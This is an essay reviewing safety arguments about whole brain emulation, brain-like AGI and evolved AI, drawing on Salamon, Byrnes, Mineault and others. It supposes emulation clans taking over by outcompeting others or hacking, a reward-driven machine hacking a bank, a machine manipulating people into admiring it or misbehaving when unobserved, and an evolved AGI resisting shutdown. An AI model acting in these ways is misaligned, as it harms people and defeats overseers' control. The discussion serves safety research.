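The main safety argument for copying human brains is that human behavior is already familiar. Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on work with Carl Shulman, describes emulations as "a relatively known quantity" compared with other AI. The range of possible goals seems far wider than the range found in humans or even in animals, so a machine designed from scratch could easily end up with goals that leave no room for people. A copied person would care about much the same things as the original. Researchers could also test a copy more thoroughly than any job applicant, by restarting it from the same saved state and watching how it behaves in a given role.

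However, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), in *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, note that people wage war and favour their own group, and that simply replicating them would reproduce these faults along with their virtues. Even a copy of an admirable person might change, since identical twins can turn out very differently.

A copy would also be in a situation that no person has faced. Its owner could duplicate it onto every available computer, speed it up with faster hardware and alter its brain. Salamon warns that a clan of copies of one person could take over, either by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking. Emulations could also design other AI faster than people can, so a world with emulations would probably soon change.

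Salamon still thinks emulation probably improves humanity's chances, partly because it could give us more time to work on safety. If the leading country were four years ahead of its rivals, as the United States was with the atomic bomb, emulations running 1,000 times faster than people could do 4,000 years' worth of safety work in that time.

The hardware makes this unlikely, at least at first. Brain simulations often advance in steps of 0.1 milliseconds. At 1,000 times human speed, each step would have to finish in 0.1 microseconds, but a message between chips in a data centre takes about a microsecond. Early copies would also be expensive. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, Schons's estimate of 20,000 graphics chips for one human brain comes to $40,000 an hour, which is 200 times the fee of a professional who charges $200 an hour.

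Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes what might happen once copies become cheap. As Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* summarises it, about 1,000 scanned people give rise to competing clans with billions or even trillions of copies each. The human economy doubles about every 15 years, while Hanson expects the emulations' economy to double at least every month. Monthly doubling would multiply it by about 17 million in two years. Most copies would earn only enough to pay for their hardware and energy. According to Salamon, competition could also wear away human values if employers can select or engineer skills separately from the rest of a personality, so a population descended from kind people might not stay kind.

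Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* suggests that fast emulated minds might handle threats such as global warming and nuclear weapons better than people do. But if they all lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson proposes, a few bombs could destroy the whole population.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. The cost estimate above supports this. They also think its safety depends heavily on computer security. If owners can protect their computing time, emulation looks comparatively safe, and publishing the technology openly would make it safer. If attackers can easily steal computing time, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries, and openness may add to the danger.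 Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour openness.

Shulman (2012) writes in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?* that it would be reassuring if the first widely used emulations were mentally stable, loyal and humane. Small errors in emulating a brain might be enough to prevent this. Drugs such as benzodiazepines impair memory through modest chemical changes, so an emulation with slightly wrong plasticity rules might resemble a person permanently on such a drug.

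The copies might be conscious, so testing and correcting them also raises a moral question. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) discusses the tension between making AI systems safe and not mistreating those that deserve moral consideration.

### Would a partial copy come first?

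Even if a faithful copy would be safe, the research leading to it might not be. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom predicted that a crude emulation with "a distorted human-ish mind" would come before a faithful one. Even earlier, the research would probably lead to neuromorphic AI, meaning AI based loosely on the brain's principles. Eth (2017) reports that Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI less safe than either an emulation or an AGI built from the ground up. It would be messier than a designed system and would not have a particular person's values.

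Salamon recognised the same difficulty. Emulation needs fast hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and progress in any of these also helps people who want to build brain-like AI. It is unclear whether emulation or brain-like AI would benefit more.

The 2026 essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* develops the worry into an argument against the whole field:

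1. A full emulation has to reproduce many features of the brain, and some are much harder to measure than others. Electrical signals that last milliseconds are easier than changes in synapses and gene activity that take hours or days.
2. Researchers will therefore solve some of the problems long before the rest. Solving anywhere from 5% to 95% of them could give AI developers useful methods without producing anything like a person.
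3. AI developers are well placed to use such methods, and some are already looking for them. A company called Flourish has raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

The essay argues that a complete emulation would be valuable, and worth its risks given the danger from other AI. The objection is that a project is much more likely to stall partway than to finish. Machine learning could fill the gaps and make the model more capable, but not necessarily more human. The result might resemble a person for 30 seconds, then slowly become less like one as it applied a learning rule that no human has.

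Something similar happened on a small scale when some of Lappalainen's fly networks learned to detect motion well without reproducing the fly's own mechanism. A minimal brain emulation would not prevent the drift either, because it doesn't have to include plasticity.

One possible reply to the critics is to scan a brain first and understand it later. Eckersley and Sandberg think this order may be safer, though they call the prediction weak and dependent on the scenario. A team that copied a brain without learning how it worked would have less to leak, but nobody knows how to do this. To supply what a connectome leaves out, modellers have to study neurons, fit parameters and test small circuits, and that work produces the partial results the critics fear.

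Neuroscience has also added little to recent AI, such as the networks that now prove theorems. The critics reply, fairly, that the field has not advanced far enough to be useful, but this means the danger depends on progress that nobody has come close to making. The danger would be more serious if the brain's way of learning from few examples turned out to be the main thing that trained networks lack.

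The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes shares much of the concern but makes an exception for connectomics. Wiring maps alone do not reveal the brain's learning algorithm, and they could help researchers understand the brain's motives. Mineault and colleagues suggest, for example, using them to find which parts of the cortex send input to the neurons that signal reward.

In many forecasts, AGI arrives before the first human brain emulation, so a plan to use emulations to make AGI safe could work only if countries held back other AI for years.

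### Intelligence without human motives

Byrnes gives the most detailed account of what might go wrong with a brain-like AGI. Byrnes's theory, as Mineault and colleagues summarise it, divides the brain into two systems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, the cerebellum and parts of some deeper structures, starts with almost no knowledge and learns during life. Byrnes roughly estimates that it makes up 96% of the brain. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that the genome largely fixes. These circuits send the learning subsystem its rewards, including those behind hunger, pain and affection.

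On this view, a squirrel's cortex and a human's may run similar learning algorithms, but the squirrel gets a reward for burying nuts and the human for winning friends. An engineer who copied only the learning algorithm would have to write the rewards. Some, such as a reward for curiosity, may be necessary for the machine to become intelligent, but those that produce sympathy, guilt and a sense of fairness probably are not. As evidence, Byrnes points to some sociopaths who understand the world, make elaborate plans and can explain ethics correctly, yet feel little desire to behave ethically. This is good evidence that someone can be intelligent without being kind, though even sociopaths have some social drives and grew up among people.

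A developer would therefore be tempted to choose whatever reward produced useful work. For example, a company might reward its machine for every increase in a bank balance. At first the machine would look for profitable business, but a more capable version might hack the bank instead because that is easier.

Jeff Hawkins holds a similar two-part view of the brain but is far less worried, partly because a cortex by itself has no goals. Byrnes replies that nobody plans to build a cortex by itself. This seems right, since a machine with no goals would do no useful work, and any reward that makes it useful also influences its goals.

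As Byrnes explains in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, raising the machine in a loving family would not make it safe. A good upbringing works on a child who already wants affection and approval, and the machine may lack those drives. Byrnes sees two broad alternatives, either building a machine to pursue a specific goal that people have chosen or giving it something like human social instincts.

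*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) explores the second. Byrnes would start with two rewards:

- **Sympathy Reward** makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering.
- **Approval Reward** applies when the other person is thinking about you, and leads to pride, helpfulness and respect for social norms.

Byrnes would leave out the rewards for seeing enemies suffer and for provoking them. Neither of the remaining two rewards is safe alone. A powerful machine with only Sympathy Reward might keep everyone permanently drugged, because drugged people feel good. A machine rewarded only for approval might manipulate people into admiring it.

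The combination has problems too. People feel sympathy for some things and not others, and a machine could draw the line in the wrong place, ignoring humans as most people ignore bacteria or spending resources on the welfare of teddy bears. People may also behave well partly because they might get caught misbehaving, and a much more intelligent machine could be sure it wouldn't be. Byrnes counters that people can take pride in honesty with nobody watching, but leaves the question open. The same question applies to a copied person with great power, so human instincts do not remove the risk even when the copy is perfect.

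All this rests on a theory of the brain that researchers have only partly tested. Cell atlases partly support it, because most of the brain's genetically distinct cell types lie below the cortex, probably in the regions Byrnes assigns to steering. Songbirds clearly show how an innate system can use a learned goal. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, and dopamine neurons then fire more when its own attempt sounds better than expected and less when it sounds worse. Nobody has traced human compassion in comparable detail. Mineault and colleagues add that human rewards change with age and circumstances and many fade once the need is met, whereas a conventional machine reward stays fixed.

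### Borrowing only the safe parts

Mineault and colleagues, several of whom also work on brain emulation and NeuroAI, think researchers should copy selected features of the brain rather than all of it. The features they suggest include robust perception, cooperation and caution when exploring. They assess eight approaches, from detailed brain simulation to using neuroscientists' methods to study artificial networks, and prefer those that improve safety without adding much capability.

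Inferring the brain's goals from its activity is difficult because artificial networks trained for different purposes can match recordings equally well. In one experiment, a network that predicted the next word and another that translated German into English predicted the brain responses of people who spoke only English equally well. Scores on the visual part of the Brain-Score benchmark have also stayed nearly flat for six years, so they give little guidance on which goals are closer to the brain's.

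Neuroscience may also be too slow. The computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months, so it would grow roughly 75- to 1,400-fold in the five years or so that electrode recordings take to double in size.

Much of the later work has emphasised capability more than the roadmap did. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) recommends adding actions, hierarchical structure and a memory for events to today's models, partly to make them safer and easier to interpret. These additions would probably make the models more capable too. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), expect neuroscience to improve the scope and efficiency of AI, and include analyses of the risks. A later 2026 paper with the same main title, which came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop, concentrates on AI's weakness in the physical world, its brittle learning and its heavy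 use of energy and data. Progress on these problems would be useful, but it is also the kind that worries critics of emulation research.

### What an evolved machine would want

An evolved system might have no human motives, because evolutionary search selects candidates by their behavior, whatever motives produce it. Suppose a search selects simulated animals by how much food they find, and all the food in their world is red. One animal seeks food and another seeks red things. Both find all 100 pieces, so they get the same score. If someone moves them to a world with red poison, only the first survives. The designers could add red poison to the original world, but they would have to think of it first, and a general intelligence would face far more situations than anyone could list.

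Human appetite is an example of a drive that worked well in the conditions it evolved in and badly in new ones. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate enough to survive and produced a drive for food that never switches off completely, since the body can store the surplus as fat. Mineault and colleagues note that researchers have blamed this drive, along with widely available, very tasty food, for the obesity epidemic.

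A search that evolves creatures able to learn, as Clune's AI-generating algorithms would, could also evolve the rewards they learn from. The designers would then control only the score used to select creatures, and would have to work out afterwards what the creatures found rewarding. If an AGI emerged from competition like that in Avida, its ancestors would all have been good at surviving and spreading, so it might resist being switched off.

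Gradient descent has a related weakness, because it corrects a network's outputs and affects its goals only indirectly. But language models learn from text in which people explain what they value, while an evolved system might never be exposed to human ideas. On this point, a trained network has the advantage.

Mineault and colleagues propose an evolutionary curriculum to make evolved goals more human. Agents would pass through stages that resemble the evolution of animals, and each generation would inherit its abilities through a small artificial genome. They compare the aim to domestication, which works because people and domestic animals share brain circuits for social behaviour. To check the result, they would test whether the agents make human-like mistakes and balance risk against reward as animals do. These are tests of behaviour, so an agent could pass them with goals that resemble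 an animal's only in the situations tested.
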